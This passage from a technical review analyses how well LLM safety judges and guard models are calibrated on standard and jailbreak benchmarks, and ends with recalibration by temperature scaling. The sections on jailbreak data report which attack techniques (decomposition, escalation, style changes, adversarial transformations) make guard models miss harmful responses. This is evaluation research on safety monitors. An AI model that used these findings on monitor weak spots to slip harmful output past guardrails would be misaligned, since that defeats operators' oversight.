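| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% | 19.4% |
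| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% | 26.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% | 22.7% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8% |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0% |

Chance explains little of this. Even on the smallest mixed set, which has 359 prompts, the noise floor is about 5% at a confidence of 0.75 and much lower for judges whose confidence is mostly near 1.

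A judge's ECE can vary widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE is 5.0% on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set. HarmBench-Llama's is 15.1% on HarmBench responses and 52.5% on WildGuard's test responses. HarmBench-Llama's developers used the HarmBench responses as validation data when they fine-tuned it, which partly explains the lower figure.

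No test set produces high ECE for every judge. Llama Guard has its lowest ECE, 9.0%, on the OpenAI set, where WildGuard has its highest. On the Aegis set, WildGuard has an ECE of 12.0% and Llama Guard has 29.6%. Judge developers and dataset authors define harm differently, so a judge that applies its own policy confidently will look overconfident when the labels follow a different policy. Some of the measured ECE therefore probably reflects disagreement about what counts as unsafe.

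Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident. Their reliability diagrams show overconfidence in the three Llama Guard models, WildGuard and both HarmBench classifiers, but not in MD-Judge or the two Aegis models. They also report error rates for the Llama Guard family, whose mistakes are mostly misses. On WildGuard's test prompts, the first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

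### The sets with only harmful prompts

All 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and all 239 in the HarmBench prompt set are harmful. ECE on such a set depends on how strongly a judge leans towards "unsafe", so it is a poor measure of calibration. Leaving both sets out of the ranking for calibration on prompts moves Aegis Permissive from third place to first and shrinks the gap between the best and worst judges from 14.1 percentage points to 5.2.

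The highest ECE on any of the eleven standard sets is Llama Guard's 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts. Liu and colleagues also report that the model missed 49.8% of these prompts. A judge that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above its error rate, so overconfidence alone can't explain the 68.1%. For both numbers to be right, Llama Guard would have to be overconfident when it passes harmful prompts, with an average confidence of at least 0.86, and underconfident when it flags them, with an average of at most 0.64.

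The error rates and the ECEs may also come from different runs or decision rules. Across the three Llama Guard models and seven prompt sets, ECE exceeds the error rate implied by the misses and false alarms in 19 of 21 cases, which can happen only if a model is underconfident on some prompts. On WildGuard's test prompts, for example, Llama Guard 3 has an ECE of 20.5% and an error rate of 17.7%, but most of its confidence values there are above 0.9, which leaves little room for underconfidence. It is therefore safer to treat the published ECEs as approximate.

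Llama Guard's misses on HarmBench may partly reflect the limits of its policy, because the set includes requests that violate copyright.

### Ten judges on the same items

Hu built Safety-Flag from seven existing benchmarks, with 198 to 200 items from each. BeaverTails supplies prompt–response pairs, XSTest and WildGuard supply prompts, and Aegis supplies prompts or interactions. ToxiChat contains offensive and inoffensive dialogue, ToxiGen contains statements about groups of people, and Ethics contains descriptions of moral and immoral actions. About half of each benchmark's items are harmful. The judges are six general chat models and four guard models, all tested on the same items.

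The chat models chose between (A) flag and (B) don't flag, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Hu recorded both that rating and the renormalised probability of the chosen letter. ECE uses ten equal-width bins, but a two-label task can fill only five of them. The 95% intervals come from 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the items.

| Chat model | Token ECE (95% interval) | Equal-mass ECE | Verbalised ECE | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
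|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 (0.105–0.153) | 0.124 | 0.040 | 54% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 (0.148–0.188) | 0.167 | 0.105 | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 (0.175–0.216) | 0.194 | 0.086 | 26% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 (0.175–0.222) | 0.197 | 0.166 | 10% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 (0.343–0.395) | 0.367 | 0.189 | 8% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 0.126 (0.110–0.145) | 0.123 | 0.088 | 9% | 19% |

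Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because it ran at different numerical precisions on different benchmarks.

With about 1,400 verdicts in five bins, the noise floor is roughly 0.02 or less, so all six models are clearly miscalibrated. None of them is close enough to perfect calibration to make bootstrap intervals unreliable. The intervals for OLMo and Llama-3.1-8B are clearly separate, but those for Gemma, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral overlap, so the order of those three is less certain.

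Hu correctly concludes from the equal-mass figures that the differences don't depend on the binning, but this check could hardly have failed. Averaged over the six models, confidence is 94% and accuracy is 74%, a signed gap of 0.20, and ECE is also 0.20. When a judge is overconfident in nearly every bin, ECE is close to the signed gap however the bins are drawn. These ECEs therefore measure little beyond how far average confidence exceeds accuracy.

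Verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than token confidence for all six models, but it was worse at identifying mistakes. Hu measured this by ranking the verdicts by confidence and averaging the error rate among the most confident ones over every possible cut-off, so a lower score is better. All six models scored better with token confidence. OLMo, for example, scored 0.246 with token confidence and 0.305 with verbalised confidence. An operator choosing verdicts for human review would do better to use the token probabilities, despite their higher ECE.

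**Sample size.** Hu tested whether 200 items per benchmark are enough by drawing smaller samples from the same items 200 times. Hu then compared how each sample ranked the five ranked models with the full ranking. For pooled ECE, the average rank correlation was 0.87 with 50 items per benchmark, 0.94 with 100 and 0.95 with 150. The F1 ranking was more stable, with a correlation of 0.99 at 50 items per benchmark.

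This result is weaker than it looks. A sample of 150 items shares three quarters of its data with the full set, so some agreement is automatic. The test also uses pooled ECE, so 50 items per benchmark means 350 verdicts in total. It doesn't show that 50 or even 200 verdicts are enough to measure ECE within one benchmark, where the noise floor at 200 verdicts can reach about 0.05. Because the test compares rankings, it can't detect an upward bias that affects every model. The choice of benchmarks matters more than the number of items. When Hu dropped Aegis, the rank correlation with the full ECE ranking fell to 0.70.

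**Label quality.** Hu asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to relabel 25 items from each benchmark except ToxiGen. Overall agreement with the original labels was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89 and 0.87. On Aegis, kappa was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models almost always agreed with each other. Those values correspond to roughly four or five disputed labels out of 25. If the two models are right, a flawless judge with confidence near 1 would have an ECE between about 0.15 and 0.20 on the 25 Aegis items. The sample is too small to establish that the original labels are wrong, but wrong labels can make an accurate judge look overconfident.

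**Guard models.** Hu left out Ethics for this comparison because moral judgments fall outside what guard models are meant to detect.

| Guard model | Average ECE | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 0.076 | 17% | 19% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.092 | 11% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.155 | 35% | 5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.178 | 50% | 4% |
| Average of six chat models | 0.205 | 18% | 33% |

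Aegis and WildGuard were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same name. Without those overlapping pairs, the guard models' average ECE is 0.13, still below the chat models' 0.205. But without Llama-3.1-8B, the chat models' average falls to about 0.17, close to ShieldGemma's ECE and not far above Llama Guard 3's. Qwen2.5-32B, which has no moderation training, has an ECE of about 0.14 and is better calibrated than both ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma has a high miss rate because its policy covers only four types of harm.

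### Why the lowest pooled ECE belongs to a judge that misses half the harm

OLMo-2-7B has the lowest pooled ECE of the five ranked chat models, but it also misses the largest share of harmful items. Its accuracy is 68%, so an ECE of 0.127 implies an average confidence of about 0.80, compared with roughly 0.99 for Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B. Those two models label more items correctly, but OLMo has a lower ECE because its probabilities are less extreme.

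Hu also reports OLMo's results by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 94% | 7% | 0.446 |
| Ethics | 79% | 3% | 0.184 |
| ToxiChat | 66% | 2% | 0.166 |
| ToxiGen | 72% | 1% | 0.156 |
| XSTest | 16% | 9% | 0.116 |
| WildGuard | 31% | 6% | 0.096 |
| Aegis | 21% | 41% | 0.039 |

On BeaverTails, OLMo flagged 6% of the harmful pairs and 7% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them. It was right about half the time, and an ECE of 0.446 at that accuracy implies an average confidence of roughly 0.94. That ECE is far higher than a calibrated judge could get by chance on 200 items. On Aegis, the ECE was 0.039, which is within the range a calibrated judge might score.

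OLMo's pooled ECE and the average of its benchmark ECEs differ by 0.045, compared with at most 0.005 for the other five chat models. OLMo was probably underconfident on XSTest, where it got about 88% of the items right, and this offset some of its overconfidence on other benchmarks. Its noise floor is also higher than the other models' because its confidence is middling.

BeaverTails makes up a seventh of Safety-Flag, so its calibration error can contribute as much as 0.064 to OLMo's pooled ECE, half of the total. If BeaverTails made up only 2% of the items, the same error would contribute less than 0.01 and would be hard to notice in the pooled figure.

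OLMo may flag so rarely partly because it is biased toward answering "(B)". Hu swapped the two letters on three benchmarks, so that "(B)" meant "flag". On Ethics, OLMo's miss rate fell from 80% to 2% and its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. On WildGuard, misses fell from 33% to 9% and false alarms rose from 5% to 31%. Hu didn't report ECE for the swapped version, but it almost certainly changed too, given how much the verdicts changed. Hu didn't test the swap on BeaverTails, but the 0.446 there might also change considerably with a different prompt.

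Llama-3.1-8B has the opposite tendency, and most of its ECE of 0.368 comes from harmless items that it flags. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same model trained on another model's written reasoning, had an ECE of 0.109 and a false-alarm rate of 17%. So further training can greatly change a judge's calibration, even when its size and architecture stay the same.

### Test difficulty and the ten per cent rule

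Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10% as poor calibration, but neither their paper nor their conference slides give a source for the threshold. An overconfident judge can pass it, because accuracy limits how large such a judge's ECE can be. For example, a judge that is right 95% of the time and gives every verdict a confidence of 1 has an ECE of only 5%, even though its confidence scores can't help identify which verdicts are wrong. A calibrated judge can also fail by chance when tested on 50 items.

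A fixed threshold also does not adjust for the difficulty of the test. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 general models for verbalised confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. One explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it stays too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The models were also overconfident on the set closest to a judge's work, which asked whether a given answer was true or a deliberate fabrication.

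Radharapu and colleagues found that calibration also depends on difficulty for judges that compare pairs of answers. They used RewardBench, a relatively easy set of about 3,000 pairs that includes some on safety, and JudgeBench, a harder set of 620 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. With verbalised confidence, the ECE of Llama 70B was 0.045 on RewardBench and 0.145 on JudgeBench. For a Llama 8B model fine-tuned as a judge, it was 0.007 and 0.263. Both judges would pass the ten per cent rule on RewardBench and fail it on JudgeBench. If a judge reports 95% confidence every time, its ECE is zero on a test where it gets 95% right and 0.25 on one where it gets 70% right.

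To improve calibration, Radharapu and colleagues proposed a linear probe, a small regression that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its verdict is correct. The probe lowered Llama 70B's ECE from 0.145 to 0.077 on JudgeBench but raised it from 0.045 to 0.067 on RewardBench, because its confidence estimates were too low on easy pairs. They suggest that low estimates could be useful where errors have serious consequences. They don't report safety pairs separately when comparing the two benchmarks, so their results can't confirm this for safety judges.

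These results suggest that most judges will look well calibrated on a safety test full of blatant requests. It is therefore risky to compare ECEs from different test sets. In the two audits, Llama Guard 3 had an average ECE of 16.1% on the prompt sets of Liu and colleagues, 24.0% on their response sets and 15.5% in Safety-Flag.

### Newer guard models

The nine guard models in the first audit date from 2023 and 2024. Hu's study is recent, but most of its judges are from the same period, and the newest of its six chat models, OLMo 2, has a technical report from January 2025. There is less evidence on later guard models, and most of it comes from papers that propose a competing method.

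Qwen3Guard's average ECE was 13.8% on the seven benchmarks that Lek and colleagues used to test their own model, LLaDA-Guard. That is within the 7.6% to 17.8% range of the older guard models in Hu's study, though the two studies used different sets of benchmarks.

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* covers the most models, with 18 guard models from the Granite Guardian, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and GuardReasoner families tested on ten benchmarks. Before correction, their ECEs ranged from 6% to 28%, similar to the range Liu and colleagues found two years earlier. BeaverTails also remains difficult. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training meant to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 more consistent between paraphrases reduced its ECE on that benchmark, but the ECE was still 23%.

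*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict with one that outputs only a label. The label-only model had an ECE of 4.3%. For the reasoning model, 99.8% of the scores were effectively zero or one, probably because the verdict is almost certain once the reasoning is written. An operator who could tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless items would keep about a tenth of the reasoning model's recall, because there are almost no intermediate scores at which to set a threshold.

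*ProbGuard* (2026) reports ECE for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Qwen3Guard, but on partial responses rather than finished ones. The paper takes the first 5 to 20 tokens of a response, samples 16 continuations, and compares a guard model's score with the estimated risk that the response will turn out to be unsafe. A guard model that is well calibrated on finished responses could still do badly on this test, because the harm may not have appeared in the text yet.

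## Calibration and errors on jailbreak data

Most inputs in the standard test sets were ordinary requests, not written to get past a filter. There is less evidence on jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues measured ECE on a set of about 600, while several larger audits counted judges' errors but did not measure calibration.

### ECE on 602 jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues took 602 jailbreak prompts and their responses from HarmBench's validation data. The prompts came from several attack methods, including GCG. Six of the nine guard models judged the prompts alone, and all nine judged the responses together with their prompts. Liu and colleagues had also tested the same models on standard sets, which included 239 plain HarmBench requests and 596 of these responses, paired with the plain request instead of the jailbreak. The table gives ECE on all four sets.

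| Guard model | Plain prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Responses with plain request | Responses with jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis Defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% | 26.1% | 21.5% |
| Aegis Permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% | 18.0% | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% | 12.8% | 13.1% |
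| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 17.7% | 12.9% |

The six models that judged both jailbreak prompts and the responses to them had an average ECE of 50.8% on the prompts and 20.5% on the responses. The published average for prompts, 54.0%, leaves out WildGuard. Liu and colleagues suggest that, compared with the responses, jailbreak prompts differ more from the text guard models usually process.

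The mix of labels could also explain the lower ECE on responses. HarmBench requests are all harmful by design, but people labelled only 270 of the 596 responses harmful. A judge that labelled everything safe with a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of 100% on the harmful-only prompts and 45% on the responses. The lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that judges are better calibrated on responses.

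ECE was 29 to 37 points higher on jailbreak prompts than on plain prompts for Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, nearly the same for Llama Guard, and lower for both Aegis models. The two sets contain different requests, so jailbreaking may not be the only cause of these differences.

The two response columns allow a cleaner comparison, because the responses are nearly the same and only the prompt differs. The average ECE was 19.8% with the plain request and 20.3% with the jailbreak. With the jailbreak, ECE rose by 7 to 12 points for Llama Guard and the two HarmBench classifiers and fell by 5 to 6 points for four other judges. The HarmBench classifiers normally receive the plain request, so jailbreak prompts are unusual inputs for them. On this evidence, the jailbreak text affects individual judges' calibration on responses but doesn't generally worsen it.

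### WildGuard's F1 and ECE don't fit together

Liu and colleagues present WildGuard as a judge that classifies very well but whose confidence is unreliable. It had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. However, overconfidence can't explain such a high ECE alongside that F1.

F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + E), where TP is the number of harmful prompts the judge flagged and E is its number of errors. WildGuard's F1 is 0.928, so E is 0.155 times TP. Since TP and E together can't exceed the number of prompts, WildGuard was wrong on at most 13.4% of them, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless labels. If every prompt is harmful, the error rate is exactly 13.4%.

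Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points would have to come from underconfidence. WildGuard's average confidence when it was right could then be no higher than 0.75. That is possible on unusual inputs, but most of its confidence values on its own test prompts were above 0.9. The alternative is that the F1 and the ECE came from different runs, labels or decision rules, as the published results on standard sets also suggest. The code is public, so a rerun could settle the question. Until then, these two figures are not evidence that a judge can have a high F1 on jailbreaks and be severely overconfident.

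### Ten response models, a few dozen responses each

Liu and colleagues also split the responses by the model that wrote them. They kept ten subsets of 33 to 69 responses each and dropped 62 responses from other models. They again used 15 bins, but a two-label judge can fill only eight of them. WildGuard's ECE was 13.1% on the whole set but averaged 19.8% over the ten subsets.

Part of this increase is noise. On 54 verdicts, the average subset size, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an expected ECE of about 7% if its confidence were mostly high, and 13% if its verdicts were spread evenly over the eight bins at an average confidence of 0.75. Noise adds less to the ECE of a miscalibrated judge. If WildGuard were 12 points too confident in every bin, its expected ECE would be about 12% on 602 verdicts and roughly 15% to 17% on 54. Noise would then account for 3 to 5 of the 6.7 points.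 The rest could come from real calibration errors that have opposite signs in different subsets and cancel when the subsets are binned together.

Such cancellation is easier to see for Aegis Permissive, whose ECE was 12.1% on the whole set but averaged 27.6% over the subsets. Noise on this scale would raise an ECE of 12% to about 17%, leaving about 10 points of the difference unexplained.

WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's responses to 37.3% on Koala's, across ten response models. With about 60 verdicts per model and an accuracy of 80%, ECE varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The 28-point gap between Qwen and Koala is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even after allowing for the fact that these are the two most extreme of the ten results. The other eight ECEs, between 11.2% and 25.4%, vary about as much as expected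 by chance, so their order means little.

Llama Guard's ECE also varies too much to be noise, from 10.5% on Llama 2's responses to 49.4% on Solar's. But its F1 on Llama 2's responses was 44.4%, its lowest on any subset. A judge can have both a low F1 and a low ECE when few responses are harmful, because it can miss many of the harmful ones and still be right most of the time. The difference in ECE may therefore reflect how often each model complied with the attacks as well as how its responses are written.

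Seven of the nine judges had their lowest ECE on Qwen's responses, which suggests that these were easier to judge. Because all nine judged the same 62 responses, their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be.

Liu and colleagues suspect that judges trained on responses from a single model are inconsistent. The averages fit this, since WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers, whose training data came from several models, have the lowest average ECE over the subsets. But the spread between response models doesn't fit, since ECE varied by 28 points for WildGuard and only about 19 points for each Aegis model, which was trained on one model's responses.

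HarmBench-Llama's ECE fell instead, from 27.1% on the whole set to an average of 20.1% over the subsets. If the verdicts and bins are the same, pooled ECE can't exceed the average weighted by subset size, which is 19.7%. To account for the difference, the 62 dropped responses would need an ECE of at least 92%, which would require the judge to be almost certain and almost always wrong on them.

More likely, the two analyses used different inputs. With the plain request, HarmBench-Llama's pooled ECE is 15.1%, which is compatible with the subset figures. The weighted subset average is at least as high as the plain-request figure for eight of the nine judges, but at least as high as the jailbreak figure for only five. Liu and colleagues describe the subsets as a split of the jailbreak set, but the numbers look more like a split of the plain-request version. If so, the right comparison for WildGuard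 is 12.8%, which changes little. The excess for Aegis Permissive shrinks because its plain-request ECE is 18.0%.

### What error rates imply about calibration

The larger audits of judges on jailbreaks report errors, which constrain ECE but don't determine it. ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and confidence is at least 0.5, so a judge that is right on only 30% of a category has an ECE of at least 0.20 there. If its mean confidence is 0.95, its ECE is at least 0.65.

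The error rate alone doesn't show whether a judge with accuracy above 50% is calibrated. For example, a judge that is wrong on 10% of plain requests and 30% of jailbreaks can be calibrated on both if its mean confidence is 0.90 on plain requests and 0.70 on jailbreaks.

### Audits against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests the judges Llama Guard 3, an Aegis model, HarmBench-Llama and JailJudge on responses that four open-weight models gave to 100 HarmBench requests under direct prompting and four attacks. Human labellers rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or higher as harmful. To compare categories, the researchers drew 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of attack and response model.

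Average accuracy on the balanced data was close to chance; the paper reports 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy varied with the combination of attack and model. With direct prompting, HarmBench-Llama was right on 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Accuracy also varied by request, and keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest for the judges raised the average to 70%. On some of the other requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong, so agreement between judges is a poor substitute for confidence.

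JailJudge's scores barely separated harmful from harmless responses by Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack. A judge with an AUROC near 0.5 can be calibrated only if it gives almost every response a probability equal to the base rate of harmful responses, so a judge with varied or extreme scores must be miscalibrated.

These results look worse than they would on all attack outputs because StrongREJECT, the automatic judge used to select responses for human labelling, filtered out most of the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right. Of the 6,642 labelled responses, 1,437 (22%) were harmful. Balancing then raised the harmful share to 50%, so an ECE computed on this set would not apply to unfiltered responses.

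Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used the 596 HarmBench responses without such a filter and compared HarmBench-Llama with three small chat models prompted to grade. The last column gives the attack success rate that each judge would report, calculated from Gao's precision and recall. The rate is 45% by the human labels.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Reported success rate |
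|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Llama | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.901 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.621 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.571 | 3% |

Gao did not tune the grading instruction, so its wording may explain some of the low recall. The paper's subtitle uses "calibration" to mean agreement with human labels, and Gao reports no ECE. If Qwen2.5-3B had a mean confidence of 0.95, its ECE would be at least 0.38.

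HarmBench-Llama classified 90% of responses correctly here and close to half correctly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The filter probably explains much of the difference, but the two evaluations also used different response models and definitions of harm, and the classifier was tested here on its own validation data.

Gao's accuracy figures can also be used to check the ECEs that Liu and colleagues report. Gao found that HarmBench-Llama was wrong on 9.9% of the 596 responses, but Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 15.1% for it on the same responses. Gao ran a compressed version of the classifier, but it gave the same label as the original on 98.7% of items, so compression can't explain the gap. Either HarmBench-Llama was underconfident on many of its correct verdicts or the two set-ups differed.

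Judges can also change their verdict when the harmful content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only the style of the responses raised miss rates by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset, and that deliberate attacks led some judges to classify every harmful response as safe. Gao altered responses that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text intact. The changes reversed between 57% and 100% of the verdicts for the three chat models and 3.4% for HarmBench-Llama. An attack with access to HarmBench-Llama's weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

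If two styles have the same share of harmful responses, a calibrated judge must give both the same average unsafe probability. If the average is lower for one style, the judge is miscalibrated on at least one of them. These audits report verdicts rather than probabilities, so the size of the error is unknown.

### Errors by attack technique

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler et al., 2026) compares language-model judges with encoders, which are smaller models that read the whole text at once and output a label instead of generating words. The test set had 42,899 responses from four frontier models under four techniques: single-turn prompts, context manipulation (giving a request a harmless-looking setting), decomposition (splitting it into parts) and escalation (approaching it gradually). The table gives miss rates for five judges, including two Ettin encoders.

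| Judge | Single-turn | Context | Decomposition | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin-150M | 31% | 39% | 51% | 33% |
| Ettin-400M | 13% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 53% | 55% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62% | 63% | 67% | 75% |
| Claude judge | 3% | 0.4% | 0% | 1% |

No technique was hardest for every judge. Decomposition had the highest miss rate for the smaller encoder and the lowest for the larger one, while both Llama Guard models had their highest miss rates under escalation. The Claude judge missed almost no harmful responses, but only 19% of the responses it flagged were labeled harmful.

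The labels are a serious weakness of this comparison because Jeon and colleagues took them from the benchmarks' prompts, and nobody labelled the responses. If a model refused a harmful prompt, a judge that correctly passed the refusal could be counted as having missed harm. Jeon and colleagues also say the encoders have more stable calibration, but they are referring to how often the encoders flag responses, not to whether the encoders' probabilities match observed frequencies.

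In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 538 risky queries in Chinese, produced 8,877 variants with 21 adversarial transformations, and collected answers from four models. Three language models proposed a label for each answer, and a fourth reviewed disagreements. Three human experts then checked between 20% and 80% of the cases, checking more where the models disagreed.

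On the transformed queries, the seven judges caught between 23% and 64% of unsafe responses. WildGuard had the lowest recall but also the fewest false alarms, flagging 3% of safe responses. PolyGuard flagged 69% of safe responses but caught only 43% of unsafe ones. On the original queries, 40 of the 49 combinations of judge and harm topic had error rates below 8%. On the transformed queries, every combination without PolyGuard had an error rate between 14% and 24%. Some of this rise comes from the larger share of unsafe responses, since judges that tend to label responses safe make few errors when almost all responses are safe.

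Breaking down the results by transformation is more informative than breaking them down by topic. Two of the 21 transformations produced 6% of the responses but 24% of the unsafe ones. On one of these two, 976 of the 1,072 responses with a clear label were unsafe, and no judge caught more than 26% of those. Even a judge that labeled every safe response correctly would be at most 33% accurate. A judge choosing between two labels must therefore have an ECE of at least 0.17 on this transformation, and at least 0.62 if its mean confidence is 0.95.

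This is the strongest evidence of miscalibration in a jailbreak category from any of these audits, although it depends on partly automatic labels. The transformation accounts for only 3% of the responses, so even an ECE of 0.62 there would add less than 0.02 to the pooled ECE.

### Stated confidence in multi-turn jailbreaks

In *ObjexMT*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) measured ECE for a related task. Six general chat models read 2,817 multi-turn jailbreak conversations, wrote one sentence stating what the attacker wanted, and gave a confidence from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored how closely each sentence matched the dataset's own description of the goal. Kim and colleagues counted a sentence as correct if it scored at least 0.66, a threshold they chose using 300 expert-labelled answers.

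The models were right 47% to 61% of the time. With ten equal-width bins, their ECE ranged from 0.206 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.417, well above the noise floor of about 0.02 for this many conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on 14.9% of the answers it gave with a confidence of at least 0.9, and Qwen3-235B was wrong on 47.7%.

These figures depend on the scorer. In the expert-labelled sample, experts judged 18% of the answers the scorer accepted to be wrong, while the scorer rejected only 3% of the answers they judged right. True accuracy may therefore be lower than reported, which would make an overconfident model's ECE higher.

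Accuracy also varied widely between the three sources of conversations. GPT-4.1 identified the goal in 82% of jailbreaks written by people but in only 16% of those from the automated set. It would be calibrated on both only if its average confidence fell by the same amount. These results show that stated confidence can be badly wrong on jailbreaks, but they don't give the ECE of a safety verdict, because Kim and colleagues did not ask the models whether anything was harmful. A judge can recognise a conversation as dangerous without identifying the exact goal.

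## Whether one recalibration fits every category

Recalibration can correct an overconfident judge without retraining it, by passing the judge's confidence scores through a simple formula that brings them closer to the observed accuracy. Researchers usually fit one formula to a mix of inputs, so it can work well on average and still leave one category as miscalibrated as before, or more so.

### Temperature scaling

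Temperature scaling divides a judge's logits by one fitted number, the temperature T. If d is the size of the difference between the two label logits, the new confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

A logit difference of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98. Dividing it by a temperature of 4 reduces the difference to 1 and the confidence to 0.73. Temperatures above 1 pull every confidence towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 push it towards 1. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is larger, so the labels and the miss and false-alarm rates stay the same. The ranking of verdicts by confidence doesn't change either.

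To fit T, an analyst uses labelled items to find the temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(probability given to the true label). Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with a difference of 4 and gets 73 right. At T = 1, the loss is 0.02 for each right verdict and 4.02 for each wrong one, for an average of 1.10. At T = 4, the losses are 0.31 and 1.31, and the average is 0.58. No other temperature gives a lower average, because the judge's confidence at T = 4 is 0.73, which matches its accuracy.

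When d varies between verdicts, the best temperature makes d × (confidence − correctness) sum to zero over the fitting set. Overconfidence in one category can therefore offset underconfidence in another during the fit, much as it can in pooled ECE.

### One temperature for a pooled mix

Hu recalibrated the six general chat models in Safety-Flag. Hu pooled the items from all seven benchmarks, split them at random into halves, fitted a temperature on one half and measured ECE on the other. The table shows averages over 20 such splits.

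| Chat model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.8× |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 6.0× |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.5× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 5.0× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 4.1× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 3.2× |

These are large improvements. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 on the about 700 verdicts in each held-out half, and Mistral and Gemma came close to that. Llama-3.1-8B did not, and it still flagged most harmless items.

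Both halves contained the same seven benchmarks in about the same proportions, so the experiment shows that a temperature works on new items from a similar mix of benchmarks. Hu did not report ECE by benchmark after scaling and did not recalibrate the four guard models. The uncorrected results allow a rough estimate for OLMo, assuming that every verdict on a benchmark had that benchmark's average confidence. On BeaverTails, a temperature of 2.7 would lower OLMo's average confidence from about 0.94 to 0.74 and cut its overconfidence from 0.45 to 0.24. On XSTest, where OLMo was probably underconfident, the same temperature would lower average confidence from 0.76 to 0.60 and increase the underconfidence from 0.12 to 0.27. OLMo's pooled ECE of 0.048 may be so low partly because opposite errors like these cancel when the benchmarks are pooled.

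### A temperature moved to other test sets

In a harder test, Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard model on XSTest, which has 450 prompts, and applied it to six other prompt sets. Over six models and all seven sets, average ECE fell from 21.1% to 20.5%. The drop came from XSTest itself, where ECE fell from 15.6% to about 11%. On the other six sets, average ECE rose slightly, from 22.0% to 22.1%.

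Calibration improved for all six models on the Aegis set but worsened for four of them on ToxicChat, where Aegis Permissive's ECE rose from 8.2% to 14.9%. On responses, the average ECE over nine judges fell from 21.3% to 19.8%, but it rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which was not overconfident to begin with.

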